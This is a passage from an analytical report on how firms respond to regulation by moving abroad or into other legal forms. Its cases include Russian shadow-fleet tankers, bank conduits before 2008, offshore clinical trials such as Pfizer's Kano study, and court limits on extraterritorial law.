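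A tanker with a genuine Russian registration is no longer stateless, so other navies lose their main ground for boarding it. The Robert Lansing Institute's *Russian Flag as a Shield* (2026) interprets the passage of a large group of tankers through the Channel on 19–20 September as Moscow's adaptation to the seizures. Russian warships have also begun to escort tankers. Enforcement therefore succeeded against the false flags but had much less effect on oil shipments. Sanctioned tankers still carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude that September.

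Even a ship that has been boarded may be allowed to sail on. On 13 November 2026 the EU's naval mission in the Mediterranean, IRINI, boarded the tanker *Midag*, confirmed that its flag was false and let it go. The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia’s “shadow fleet” has no port* explains why this happens. IRINI has nowhere of its own to hold a ship and depends on member states to offer a port and bear the cost. Article 110 doesn't specify what a navy may do with a ship it has confirmed is stateless, so some states detain and fine such ships and others release them. Of nearly 600 Russian tankers under EU sanctions, 442 passed through IRINI's area in 2025. The mission had confirmed 18 false flags by February 2026 and had boarded six vessels to check their flags by early November. Most tankers that European states have detained were back at sea within days or weeks.

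International rules on ship registration will not become much stricter soon. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, plans to finish guidelines in 2027 on how countries should register ships, but they will not be binding.

### Ships that need the port

Port inspection seems to work on ships that need the port. The owner of a container ship on a regular service to Rotterdam loses money every day that inspectors hold the ship, and can't switch to a port that doesn't inspect. A tanker taking Russian crude from the Baltic to Asia passes close to Europe but has no cargo to unload there. The Paris MoU's committee acknowledges that inspections can do little about ships that deliberately avoid its members' ports.

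This pattern still needs testing, because shadow tankers differ from container ships in other ways. They are older, a government protects many of them, and the profits from sanctioned oil can cover the cost of long delays. Better evidence would come from comparing similar ships on different routes, or one ship before and after it stops trading with Europe. Court records on foreign firms that depend on a country's customers allow a comparison outside shipping.

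For the pattern to hold, the port's government must also want to enforce the rule. Shadow tankers have to unload somewhere, and much of their oil goes to refiners in Asia. India's inspectors can evidently stop tankers with safety defects, but India has not joined the Western sanctions and buys Russian oil itself.

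## Statistical comparisons in finance: what banks and token issuers did when rules tightened

Finance allows closer comparisons than shipping, because a rule often covers one lender and exempts another that does nearly the same business. The statistical evidence is much stronger for moves between legal categories than for moves between countries.

### Bank capital and the $100 loan

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profits it has kept. If a bank funds a $100 loan with $92 of deposits and $8 of capital, it can lose $8 on the loan before depositors are at risk. Shareholders expect higher returns than depositors, so banks prefer to use little capital. Governments set a minimum because other banks and taxpayers bear part of the cost when a bank fails. Before 2008, the minimum was roughly 8% of a bank's assets, with safer assets counting for less.

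A bank could avoid most of this requirement by putting the loan in a conduit, a separate company that the bank set up and managed. The conduit bought the loan with money from outside investors, mostly money market funds, which typically lent for 30 days or less. The conduit's assets ran for three to five years, so it had to keep borrowing to repay earlier investors. Investors accepted this because the bank guaranteed repayment. The amount of capital the bank had to hold depended on how it worded the guarantee.

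| Where the bank puts a $100 loan | Capital required in the United States |
|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | $8 |
| In a conduit, with a credit guarantee | $8 |
| In a conduit, with a liquidity guarantee | Nothing at first, $0.80 from 2004 |

*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains why the two guarantees were nearly equivalent. Under a credit guarantee, the bank repaid investors whatever happened to the loans, while under a liquidity guarantee it repaid them unless the loans were in default. Regulators therefore assumed that investors bore the credit risk under a liquidity guarantee. But the contracts defined default by slow-moving measures, such as a downgrade below investment grade or a high rate of late payments. Investors who heard bad news could refuse to lend again, and the bank had to repay them before the loans were officially in default.

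The saving per loan was small, but the conduits needed it to make a profit. Acharya and colleagues estimate that capital cost banks about 5 percentage points a year more than short-term debt, so holding the full $8 of capital per $100 cost an extra 40 cents a year. Two banks that reported their conduit income separately earned only about 10 cents a year per $100, so with full capital they would have lost about 30 cents. At a tenth of the requirement, the extra cost was 4 cents, which left a profit of about 6 cents.

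Conduit growth closely tracked changes in the rules. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding debt in similar vehicles, and the American accounting standards board began a review that could force banks to bring conduits onto their balance sheets. Conduit borrowing stopped growing for about three years. The board tightened its rule, but most large American banks got around it by selling outsiders notes that covered the expected loss, which by one estimate was only 0.1% of a conduit's assets. In July 2004 bank regulators made the low capital charge permanent. From September 2004 to July 2007, commercial banks' conduit debt with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion to $900 billion. Conduits run by mortgage lenders and structured finance companies, which faced looser capital rules, showed no such increase.

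Acharya and colleagues also compared 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their assets made more use of liquidity guarantees. A one-standard-deviation fall in the equity ratio was associated with extra conduit debt worth about 10% of the bank's equity, compared with average conduit debt of 25% of equity. The researchers found no such relation for credit guarantees, which exposed banks to almost the same risks but did not reduce the capital they had to hold. This is good evidence that banks used liquidity guarantees to reduce their required capital, because a bank that only wanted the investments could have used either guarantee.

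Spain and Portugal required banks to hold full capital against conduit assets, and their banks set up no conduits. The rules applied to the bank guaranteeing the conduit, so the conduit's legal form made no difference. Nabilou's *Regulatory Arbitrage and Hedge Fund Regulation* recommends a similar approach for hedge funds, regulating them indirectly through their creditors, investors and trading partners.

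### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Investors then stopped renewing their loans to conduits, and conduit debt fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

Acharya and colleagues found that by the end of 2008, conduits had defaulted on only 2.5% of the debt that investors held when the run began, and none of the defaulted debt had a liquidity or credit guarantee. If the conduits' assets lost 5–15% of their value, the institutions behind them lost $68–204 billion, including $51.5–154.4 billion at commercial banks, while outside investors lost $1.7–5.2 billion. The loss rates are assumptions, since no public data exist, but outside investors bear only about 2.5% of the losses at either rate.

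Bank shares fell more when the bank had greater exposure to conduits. Over the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduit debt equalled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a bank with no conduits, after allowing for size and other differences. In the months before August, Acharya and colleagues found no significant relation between share returns and conduit exposure.

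The banks had moved loans into other companies but kept the same exposure, with less capital behind it. At the start of 2007 Citigroup's conduits had $93 billion of debt, slightly more than the bank's $91 billion of regulatory capital. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $69 billion of conduit debt and $31 billion of capital. Anyone measuring leakage by the assets on banks' balance sheets would have seen lending leave the banks and missed the exposure that remained.

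### Mortgages and the lenders that replaced banks

After the crisis, some lending did move out of banks. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, study American home loans from "shadow banks", lenders that take no deposits and face lighter regulation. Shadow banks' share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

Regulation may not have caused this, because online lenders were also improving their technology. To separate the two, Buchak and colleagues use four events that increased the burden on banks:

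- Capital requirements rose.
- Rules changed for mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a company to collect payments on a loan for a fee.
- Banks faced lawsuits over their mortgages.
- The Office of Thrift Supervision closed, and another agency took over the banks it had supervised.

Each event affected some places more than others, depending on which banks operated there. The study compares how lending changed in heavily and lightly affected places, a method called difference-in-differences. If better technology reached both kinds of place equally, its effect cancels out. Banks cut lending more in the heavily affected places, and shadow banks partly filled the gap.

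Buchak and colleagues also attribute about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. These figures depend on a mortgage market model's assumptions about borrowers and lenders, so they are less certain than the finding that banks retreated where their regulatory burden rose.

Shadow banks replaced only part of the lending that banks cut, so leakage was incomplete. For example, if banks in a county cut their lending by $100 million and shadow banks lent an extra $60 million, leakage would be 60%, and no one would make the other $40 million of loans. Whether that is a success for the rule depends on whether those loans were too risky.

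*Bank Balance Sheet Capacity and the Limits of Shadow Banks* (2018), a follow-up by the same economists, shows why some lending moved more easily. Shadow banks replaced banks where lenders could easily package loans and sell them to investors. They were much less able to make loans that a lender has to keep and fund itself, because they had no deposits. Their freedom from bank rules was therefore of limited use unless someone would buy their loans. In a later version, Buchak and colleagues estimate that disruptions in the market for resold loans, such as the central bank's purchases of securities, affect lending more than changes in capital requirements do.

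It is less clear whether the shift made the financial system riskier. Buchak and colleagues reported in a 2017 draft that shadow banks made three-quarters of loans to the most indebted borrowers, which may be a sign of greater risk. But online lenders charged 0.14–0.16 percentage points more than others and seemed to offer a better product, which looks more like ordinary specialisation than an escape from regulation. Market shares don't show who loses money when the loans go bad, which we would need to know to settle the question.

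### Swaps without a parent's guarantee

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought most swaps under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, many of its rules covered a swap between a foreign dealer and an American bank's London subsidiary if the American parent guaranteed the subsidiary's obligations. Without the guarantee, the same swap could fall outside those rules. Several large American banks then removed the guarantees from some of their London subsidiaries' swaps, which did not require moving the subsidiaries, their traders or their customers.

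The banks behind the conduits had kept their guarantees and reworded them, whereas customers in London gave up the right to demand payment from the parent if the subsidiary failed. But the parent still owned the subsidiary, so it would lose money in a failure and might rescue the subsidiary to protect its own reputation. After AIG's London losses in 2008, American regulators had good reason to worry about this remaining exposure.

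The CFTC responded by changing the connecting factor. In 2016 it adopted a rule on collateral for swaps traded without a clearing house. The rule covered foreign dealers that the CFTC supervised if an American parent included their accounts in its own, whether or not the parent guaranteed their swaps. This test was harder to avoid, because a bank can't leave a subsidiary it controls out of its accounts as easily as it can delete a guarantee from a contract. Later that year the CFTC proposed using the same test for other swap rules. In 2020 it dropped the proposal and adopted a narrower test, which excluded subsidiaries of banking groups that the Federal Reserve already supervised.

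This episode shows how banks and a regulator responded to each other. But without a comparison group, it can't show how much trading moved outside American rules because the guarantees were missing, or how much would have moved anyway.

### Lending and takeovers across borders

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because countries differ in far more than their bank rules. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, examine the loans and investments that banks from 26 countries held in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. The data assign these to the bank's home country, so a loan from an American bank's London office to a British bank counts as American lending to Britain. They measure the strictness of each country's rules with scores from three surveys of regulators.

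On average, these foreign holdings grew by 2.9% a year. They grew faster when the bank's home country was strict and the host country lenient, after allowing for income, distance, language and fixed differences between countries:

| Difference in rules | Difference in annual growth |
|---|---|
| Capital rules one standard deviation stricter in the home country | 1.05 points higher |
| Capital rules one standard deviation stricter in the host country | 0.77 points lower |
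| Host with the lightest limits on banks' activities, compared with the strictest host | 2.25 points higher |

These effects are sizeable compared with average growth of 2.9%. But creditors' legal rights in the host country mattered more. In Houston and colleagues' estimates of total inflows, a one-standard-deviation improvement in those rights added about 6 percentage points. Lenient rules also had a stronger effect in developed countries and in countries that protected property and creditors well. A poor country with weak courts would probably gain little by deregulating its banks.

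The study's design has three weaknesses. The regulatory scores come from only three surveys, so each country's score can change at most twice in twelve years. Lending booms may also lead governments to change their rules, rather than the other way round. Houston and colleagues address this second problem by predicting regulation from factors such as latitude, ethnic diversity and how long a country has been independent. That works only if these factors affect bank lending through regulation alone. This assumption is hard to believe for latitude, although the study's statistical tests did not reject it.

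A bank may also expand abroad without escaping its home country's rules, which often still apply to loans booked at headquarters. According to *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations*, foreign branches stay under home-country rules, while foreign subsidiaries are separate companies under host-country rules. Subsidiaries are therefore better evidence of arbitrage. Among 301 large banks, Houston and colleagues found that those from countries with strict rules were more likely to have subsidiaries in countries with lenient ones. This shows where banks expanded, but not whether they lent less at home as a result.

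Ongena, Popov and Udell, in *When the cat’s away the mice will play*, use data on lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries to study whether tight rules at home lead banks to take more risk abroad. Banks that faced tighter limits on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of banks with higher capital requirements. Both effects were stronger when home supervision was less efficient, which suggests that better supervision could contain some of the risk even if the rules stayed as tight.

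In a 2011 draft, Ongena and colleagues linked lower standards abroad to higher barriers against new banks at home. The later version uses almost the same sample but links lower standards abroad to lower barriers. This makes the finding on entry hard to rely on, but the finding on activity limits is the same in both versions.

Moving into a less regulated country may also be harmless. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) covers 916 cross-border deals between 1995 and 2012 in which one bank bought a majority stake in another. The buyers tended to come from more strongly regulated countries than the banks they bought. In a summary of the study, Karolyi concludes that regulatory arbitrage need not always be a concern. A well-run bank that takes over a badly run one might make it safer. But the study measures the deals partly by their effect on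 share prices, which reflect gains to shareholders better than risks to taxpayers.

Ichiue points out in a presentation on international banking that Houston and Ongena's studies use data only up to 2007 or 2008. They therefore can't show how banks responded to the stricter rules that followed the financial crisis.

### Token offerings after July 2017

Start-ups that sell digital tokens should be able to move more easily than banks. In an initial coin offering, a start-up raises money by selling newly created tokens to the public, often online to buyers in many countries. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in a report that the tokens of the DAO, an online investment scheme, were securities. The same reasoning could apply to many other offerings, so issuers had more reason to expect enforcement.

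In *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026) compare the number of offerings in eight world regions between 2014 and 2021. They estimate that Europe had 13.88 more offerings a month after the report than it would have had if it had followed the other regions. But the study's totals show that this figure gives a misleading impression of how much activity moved.

| Region | Offerings per month before July 2017 | Offerings per month afterwards | Growth |
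|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.6 | 18.7 | 7.2 times |
| Average of the other seven regions | 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.4 times |

Europe gained about 16.1 offerings a month and the average other region gained 2.2, and the difference is the estimate of 13.9. But Europe started with about five times as many offerings as the average other region, so a worldwide boom would have added more offerings there even if no issuer had moved. If Europe's offerings had multiplied by 5.4, as they did in the other regions, it would have had about 14.1 a month. It actually had 18.7, so migration or other factors specific to Europe could account for only about 4.6 a month. Europe's share of all offerings rose from 43% to 50%.

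Sharma and colleagues report a similar result in an appendix. A model that compares proportional growth implies that Europe had about 32% more offerings than expected, a substantial increase but much smaller than the main estimate.

The study also doesn't show that offerings left the United States. When Sharma and colleagues applied their method to North America instead of Europe, the estimate was slightly positive, at about 1.3 extra offerings a month. Since the method favours regions that were already large, American offerings could still have grown more slowly than the world average. The study doesn't follow individual issuers, so there is no way to distinguish companies that left America from those that would have launched in Europe anyway.

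Sharma and colleagues give two other reasons to link the increase to the American report. Europe had not been pulling away from other regions before July 2017, and when they repeated the test on each region, Europe had the largest estimate. But Europe had fewer than three offerings a month before the report, so any earlier divergence would have been hard to see. And if the report had made no difference and all eight regions were equally likely to rank first, Europe would have done so one time in eight, which is too often to rule out chance by the usual standards, even before allowing for Europe's larger size.

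Some European governments were also trying to attract these businesses. Switzerland offered early guidance on how it would treat tokens, and Malta and Gibraltar passed laws intended to attract the industry. Issuers may have gone there for clear rules as well as to avoid American ones. Without Switzerland, the UK, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, the main estimate falls by about 60%, to 5.66. Sharma and colleagues take the remaining effect as a sign that the shift was broad, but the six places account for most of the original effect.

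Sharma and colleagues say their evidence does not support strong causal claims. They cite an earlier study by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, which found that after one country imposed restrictions, offerings increased elsewhere in the short run. Some migration is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Much of the relocation may have been only on paper. The study assigns an offering to the country where the issuer is registered, if that is known, so a company with a Swiss legal entity and programmers in California counts as European. Registering abroad did not by itself free an issuer from American securities law if it still sold to Americans, and some issuers had already begun excluding American buyers as a precaution.

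## Trial registries and case investigations: clinical research and biotechnology abroad

A token issuer could relocate to Switzerland by registering a company there, but a drug company that moves a clinical trial has to recruit and treat participants in the new country. Public registries show how much testing takes place abroad, but not why a company chose a country or how it treated the participants.

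### Where companies run trials

In 2009, Seth Glickman and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the 20 largest American drug companies were running a third of their trials entirely outside the United States. *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers the drugs and biologics (such as vaccines) that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in the 2008 fiscal year. Of the 121 applications with usable records, 80% contained foreign data. Foreign sites made up 54% of all sites and enrolled 78% of the participants.

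One trial in Sweden raises that last figure considerably, because it enrolled almost 83,000 people, more than a quarter of the total. Without it, the foreign share of participants falls to about 69%. For drugs alone, the share was 57%. The auditors report that Western Europe had 58% of the foreign participants and Central and South America had 26%, but without the Swedish trial the shares are about 35% and 40%. A few very large vaccine trials may account for much of the Central and South American share too. Western Europe still had 60% of the foreign sites.

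Since then, clinical trials have grown fastest in China. *Registered Clinical Trial Trends in East Asia and the United States*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, counts trials of every kind in registries that the World Health Organization (WHO) brings together. Calea Europeană's *China, lider în desfășurarea studiilor clinice, depășind Europa și America de Nord* summarises a 2026 report by the data company IQVIA and the European drug industry's lobby, which gives figures for industry-sponsored trials.

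| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| All trials registered in China | 2,578 (2014) | 16,612 (2023) |
| All trials registered in the United States | 8,841 (2014) | 9,100 (2023) |
| China's share of industry trials | 8.3% (2018) | 22.5% (2025) |
| North America's share of industry trials | 26% (2018) | 19.5% (2025) |
| Europe's share of industry trials | 26.5% (2018) | 19.3% (2025) |

The size of the Chinese total depends on the definition. According to *Biotech rivalry between US, China intensifies* (Canakci, 2026), China's drug regulator counted only 5,215 registrations in 2025, though that was a record. The WHO platform also includes academic and observational studies. Some of the growth on that platform may come from better record-keeping, because more Chinese journals, funders and hospitals now require researchers to register trials (WHO, 2026).

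Most of the growth isn't Western research moving to China either. L.E.K. Consulting (2025) counts 1,434 new industry trials in China in 2019 and 2,694 in 2024. Chinese companies testing drugs for the Chinese market account for about 85% of the increase, and foreign companies for less than a tenth. In the IQVIA figures, 88% of trials sponsored by companies based in China took place only there. Lee and colleagues found that 1.8% of China's randomized trials in 2023 were international, compared with 13.1% of American ones. So the Western share could have fallen even if Western companies are running as many trials at home as before.

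Research can also move less directly, when a Chinese company runs a cheap first trial at home and then licenses the drug to a Western company, which pays for the later, more expensive trials. Asimov Press' *China's Clinical Trial Boom* reports that large drug companies now license about a third of their experimental molecules from Chinese laboratories, up from about a tenth a couple of years earlier. This could be leakage through rivals, but only if American rules made the earlier work too slow or expensive to do in the United States.

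### Cost, speed, patients and oversight

Most of the reasons companies test drugs abroad have little to do with escaping protections for participants. Boyd (2009), in *Clinical Research in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, discusses Glickman and colleagues' framework of factors that push research out of rich countries and pull it into poorer ones. Labour is cheaper abroad, trials can fill quickly in countries with many untreated patients, and some governments require local data before they approve a drug.

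Phase 1 trials, which test safety and dose in a small group, cost an average of $3.29 million in China and $5.8 million in the United States, according to 최's *‘바이오패권’ 넘보는 中…美 턱밑까지 추격*, a Korean newspaper article that relies on industry figures. The article puts the average length of phase 1 cancer trials at 17.2 months in China and 26.2 in the United States. These averages don't adjust for differences between the drugs or the patients.

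Chinese regulators also sped up approval. Since 2017, a company has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 days, according to Asimov Press. An American company can generally start 30 days after the FDA receives its application. China's reform brought it closer to the American system, so the remaining nine-month difference in cancer trials must come mostly from something else, such as faster recruitment.

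Critics think weak oversight is part of the attraction. *The Ethical Implications of the Global Outsourcing of Clinical Research* (2013), by the American consumer group Public Citizen, describes a business model that depends on quick, cheap trials and "minimal regulatory oversight". Glickman and colleagues cite a survey of 670 researchers in developing countries, in which only 56% said a local ethics board or health ministry had reviewed their work. But the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel found their article too negative. Riska's *Globalisering av klinisk forskning* reports his counterexample, a trial in Costa Rica of a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, which is common there. A company could have good medical reasons to run that trial in Costa Rica even if Costa Rica's rules were as strict as American ones.

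The location figures suggest that firms chose trial sites more for cost, speed and patient numbers than for weak regulation. If firms had mainly sought the weakest regulator, Western Europe would not have had most of the foreign sites in 2008. However, low costs and weak oversight often occur in the same places, and some of the savings may come from skipped reviews. National totals can't separate the two motives.

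Australia attracts many early-phase trials from foreign biotech companies, even though it is neither poor nor cheap. Under its notification scheme, an ethics committee reviews the trial's science, safety and consent procedures. The sponsor then notifies the national regulator, which usually doesn't conduct its own review, and the trial can often begin within a couple of months. A small company can also claim back up to 43.5% of its eligible research spending through the tax system, or up to $870,000 on a $2 million trial.

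An American company that runs a trial in Australia avoids the FDA's advance review. But participants still have an independent ethics committee, a right to informed consent and arrangements for compensation. Australia's regulator can inspect or stop a trial, and some high-risk products, including certain gene therapies, need its approval first. Without comparable data on injury rates, nobody can say that volunteers are equally safe in both countries. Still, trials in Australia are faster because they skip one layer of review and cheaper because of a subsidy, neither of which requires researchers to treat participants badly.

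### Ethics dumping and the Kano trial

Ethics dumping means using a poorer or less regulated country for research that would be unacceptable in the researcher's own. The European Commission popularised the term in the 2010s and funded a project called TRUST to address it. In 2018 the project produced a code of conduct for research in poorer settings, based on fairness, respect, care and honesty. Under the code, researchers should involve local people in planning, seek local ethics review and share the benefits. They should not do work in a poor country that a rich one would prohibit or severely restrict, unless local conditions justify it, for instance because the disease hardly occurs in rich countries.

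A ban without this exception would have prevented much useful research on tropical diseases. The code is voluntary for most researchers, but the Commission applies it to projects it funds, so a university that ignores it can lose a grant. A company that pays for its own trial does not face this penalty.

Pfizer paid for a trial of Trovan, an antibiotic that no country had yet approved, during a 1996 epidemic of bacterial meningitis that killed thousands of people in northern Nigeria. The American drug company sent a team to the infectious diseases hospital in Kano, where the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was already treating patients with a standard drug. The team enrolled about 200 children and gave half of them Trovan and the other half ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group. Others were left deaf, blind, paralysed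 or brain-damaged.

The families later alleged that Pfizer hadn't told them the treatment was experimental or that they could refuse it and get the charity's treatment free in the same hospital. They also claimed that Pfizer had given the comparison group too little ceftriaxone, which would make Trovan look better, and that its team left after about two weeks without proper follow-up. A Nigerian government panel concluded that the hospital had no ethics committee at the time and that the letter recording the committee's approval was backdated.

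Pfizer denied wrongdoing. It said that the Nigerian authorities knew about the trial, that parents gave spoken consent after nurses explained it, and that meningitis, not Trovan, caused the deaths and injuries. The death counts don't show whether the trial harmed the children. The difference between five and six deaths could easily be due to chance, and if the ceftriaxone dose was too low, similar results from the two drugs prove little about Trovan. But the complaint about consent doesn't depend on the medical outcome, because parents who didn't know about the experiment couldn't have agreed to it.

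The *Washington Post* brought the trial to wide attention in December 2000, and the families sued in New York the next year. The trial court dismissed the case, partly because it thought Nigeria was the proper place to hear it. In January 2009 a federal appeals court revived it by two votes to one, holding that international law prohibits medical experiments on people without their consent. The Supreme Court declined to hear Pfizer's appeal in 2010. *Globalized Clinical Trials and Informed Consent* (Annas, 2009) discusses the codes the appeals court relied on and argues that research in developing countries had not become more ethical over the previous decade.

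Nigerian authorities had meanwhile brought their own civil and criminal cases. In July 2009 Pfizer settled with Kano State for $75 million, without admitting liability. Up to $35 million was for participants and their families, $30 million for health projects in the state and $10 million for legal costs. The families settled their American lawsuits in 2011, and that August, fifteen years after the trial, the first four families received $175,000 each for children who had died.

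A company considering a similar trial would expect such countermeasures to cost it fairly little. Analysts had predicted sales of around $1 billion a year for Trovan, and a penalty that arrives after more than a decade, and only if journalists find the story, is a weak deterrent. The trial also harmed people who did not take part, because the distrust it created contributed to a boycott of polio vaccination in Kano in 2003, after which polio spread to other countries.

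### What a regulator can demand

Pfizer had wanted to use the Kano data in its American application. After FDA inspectors found inconsistencies in the records, the company withdrew its request for approval of Trovan against epidemic meningitis. Regulators' main power over foreign trials comes from their control of market approval. A company can't sell a drug in the United States or the EU without approval, so regulators there can set conditions for data from anywhere.

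The FDA has no power to require advance permission for a trial that takes place wholly abroad. But if the sponsor later submits the results, the trial must have followed Good Clinical Practice, an international standard that includes independent ethics review and informed consent. The FDA must also be able to check the data by inspecting the site if it thinks this necessary. An application that rests on foreign data alone has to meet further conditions:

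- The results must apply to American patients and American medical practice.
- Investigators of recognised competence must have carried out the studies.
- The FDA must be able to treat the data as valid without an inspection, or else be able to inspect.

Companies must show that their foreign trial results apply to American patients, an FDA official stressed in Applied Clinical Trials' *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny*. A drug might perform differently where patients have different illnesses, medicines or diets. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly, because the main trial had taken place only in China. The FDA wanted a trial that better matched American patients and treatment. The EU also requires foreign trials to follow ethical principles equivalent to its own.

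Refusing data is a severe penalty because it can waste years of work and delay sales, but it works much less well when regulators don't know what happened in a trial. For the drugs approved in 2008, the FDA inspected 45 of 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%) and 102 of 5,459 American ones (1.9%). It inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved, including Peru, which had the fourth-most participants of any country (13,628). Reviewers relied mainly on companies' assurances that they had followed Good Clinical Practice, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General.

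Another weakness is that the FDA usually inspects trials after a company applies for approval, when it can reject the data but can no longer protect the participants. The auditors warned that the agency might not know about some early trials abroad. If a drug fails in such a trial and the company abandons it, there will be no application and so no American review of what happened. The FDA's leverage is therefore strongest in late trials of successful drugs, although the risks to participants are often least understood in early trials.

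Some of the conditions protect future American patients rather than the people in the trial. The sintilimab decision depended mostly on whether the results applied in the United States, and a trial could satisfy the FDA on that point while offering its participants very little. Until 2008, the FDA's rule on foreign trials referred to the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for research. The FDA then replaced that reference with one to Good Clinical Practice, which contains much less guidance on when researchers may use a placebo or what they owe participants after the trial.

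### Treatments for patients who travel

This leverage disappears when a clinic does not plan to sell its treatment in a market with strict rules. Patients can fly to the clinic for treatment, so in the earlier inequality, the clinic loses little revenue by moving.

In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial replacement. The boy's mother carried a mutation in her mitochondria, the parts of the cell that produce energy, and had lost two children to the resulting disease. Zhang's team moved the nuclear DNA from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and fertilised it. In the United States, Congress had barred the FDA from considering applications to make heritable genetic changes to embryos. Zhang said he had gone to Mexico because it had "no rules", though some legal scholars argued that Mexican rules on reproductive research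 did apply.

The team moved only part of the work abroad. It created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico. In 2017 the FDA wrote to Zhang that exporting the embryo without permission broke the law, and told him to stop marketing the technique, but it imposed no fine. The UK had legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 under a licensing system, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. The British patients waited longer, but a regulator approved each case and the doctors planned to follow the children's health for years.

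Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, is a more organised attempt to attract such business. Companies there can choose another country's regulations or propose their own, subject to the zone's approval and insurance requirements. Minicircle, an American start-up, has offered a gene therapy there for about $25,000 that is meant to build muscle and slow ageing. The company had not shown in a large controlled trial that the treatment does either. In 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the law behind such zones was unconstitutional, but Próspera disputed the ruling's effect on its status and kept operating. A permissive host can therefore be unreliable, which makes it riskier to move anything more permanent than a small clinic there.

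Companies that want to edit human embryos have considered similar moves. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a start-up in San Francisco, had looked into working in countries that allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it was still doing laboratory research and would not try to create a baby unless it could establish that the method was safe. This is evidence that founders compare jurisdictions, but it doesn't show that Preventive has moved its work abroad.

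He Jiankui's case doesn't fit well with these, though people often mention them together. In 2018 the Chinese scientist announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He lived and worked in China, where official guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos. A court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made the conduct a specific crime. Some commentators called the affair ethics dumping because an American scientist had reportedly taken part, which the American's lawyers denied. On the court's findings it was evasion, since He hid his work from people who could have stopped him.

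### Counting abuses

An investigator with access to records and witnesses can establish facts that no registry contains, such as who wrote an approval letter or in which city an embryo was created. Investigations can also show which safeguard failed. In Kano, the approval document existed, so the trial would have passed a check for paperwork alone.

But cases don't show how often such abuses happen. Suppose journalists uncover ten abusive trials in a year when companies ran 1,000 trials in poorer countries. The rate was 1% if they found every abuse, but 10% if they found only one in ten. Journalists also look where someone has complained, and families who don't know they were in an experiment have no reason to complain. FDA inspections have the same problem as port inspections, because the agency tends to choose sites with many participants or odd-looking data. Random inspections could give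 an estimate for trials whose results reach the FDA, but not for clinics that treat travelling patients privately, because many of these clinics never register what they do.

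## Court and enforcement records: reaching firms that are based abroad

American regulators have little power over a clinic in Honduras that doesn't plan to sell anything in the United States. Most large firms are easier to reach, because they need customers, banks or technology in countries where they are not based. Court and enforcement records show how states use this dependence, and what happens when a firm lacks it.

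A state's legal authority can extend further than its power to enforce. In an old textbook example, the British Parliament could ban smoking on the streets of Paris, but Britain could enforce the ban only against smokers who later came to Britain or owned property there.

States usually justify extraterritorial rules on one of four grounds:

- Territory: some of the conduct, or some of the firm's property, is inside the country. A foreign ship in port is the simplest case.
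- Effects: the conduct takes place abroad but causes substantial harm at home. American courts have used this ground since 1945 against foreign companies that fix the price of goods sold to Americans.
- Nationality: the state regulates its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The United States even taxes its citizens who live abroad.
- Market access: the firm wants to sell in the country and has to accept its conditions.

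### Limits set by courts

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian shareholders sued an Australian bank in New York over shares they had bought in Australia. They argued that American securities law applied because the alleged deception began at the bank's mortgage subsidiary in Florida. For decades, lower courts had accepted such cases if enough of the conduct or its effects occurred in the United States. The Supreme Court rejected that approach, holding that "when a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none" (quoted in the Corporate Counsel Business Journal). Shareholders can now sue under the main anti-fraud provision only over securities listed on an American exchange or bought in the United States. A foreign company can avoid such suits by keeping its shares off American markets.

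Congress restored part of this reach within weeks. According to *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd*, a commentary on the case, the Dodd-Frank Act let the government and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but not private investors, sue over foreign transactions. The decision therefore limits what judges will read into a vague statute, but Congress can still extend a law abroad if it says so clearly.

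The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar question in *Case C-507/17* (2019), known as *Google v. CNIL*. Europeans can ask a search engine to remove certain results about them, and the French privacy regulator, CNIL, wanted Google to remove those results from its sites worldwide. Google refused, according to *Google v CNIL*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB. The court held that EU law requires removal only from the versions of the search engine for EU countries. Google must also effectively prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from finding the results on its other sites, for instance by geo-blocking (using a visitor's location to decide what to show). But the court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in a particular case.

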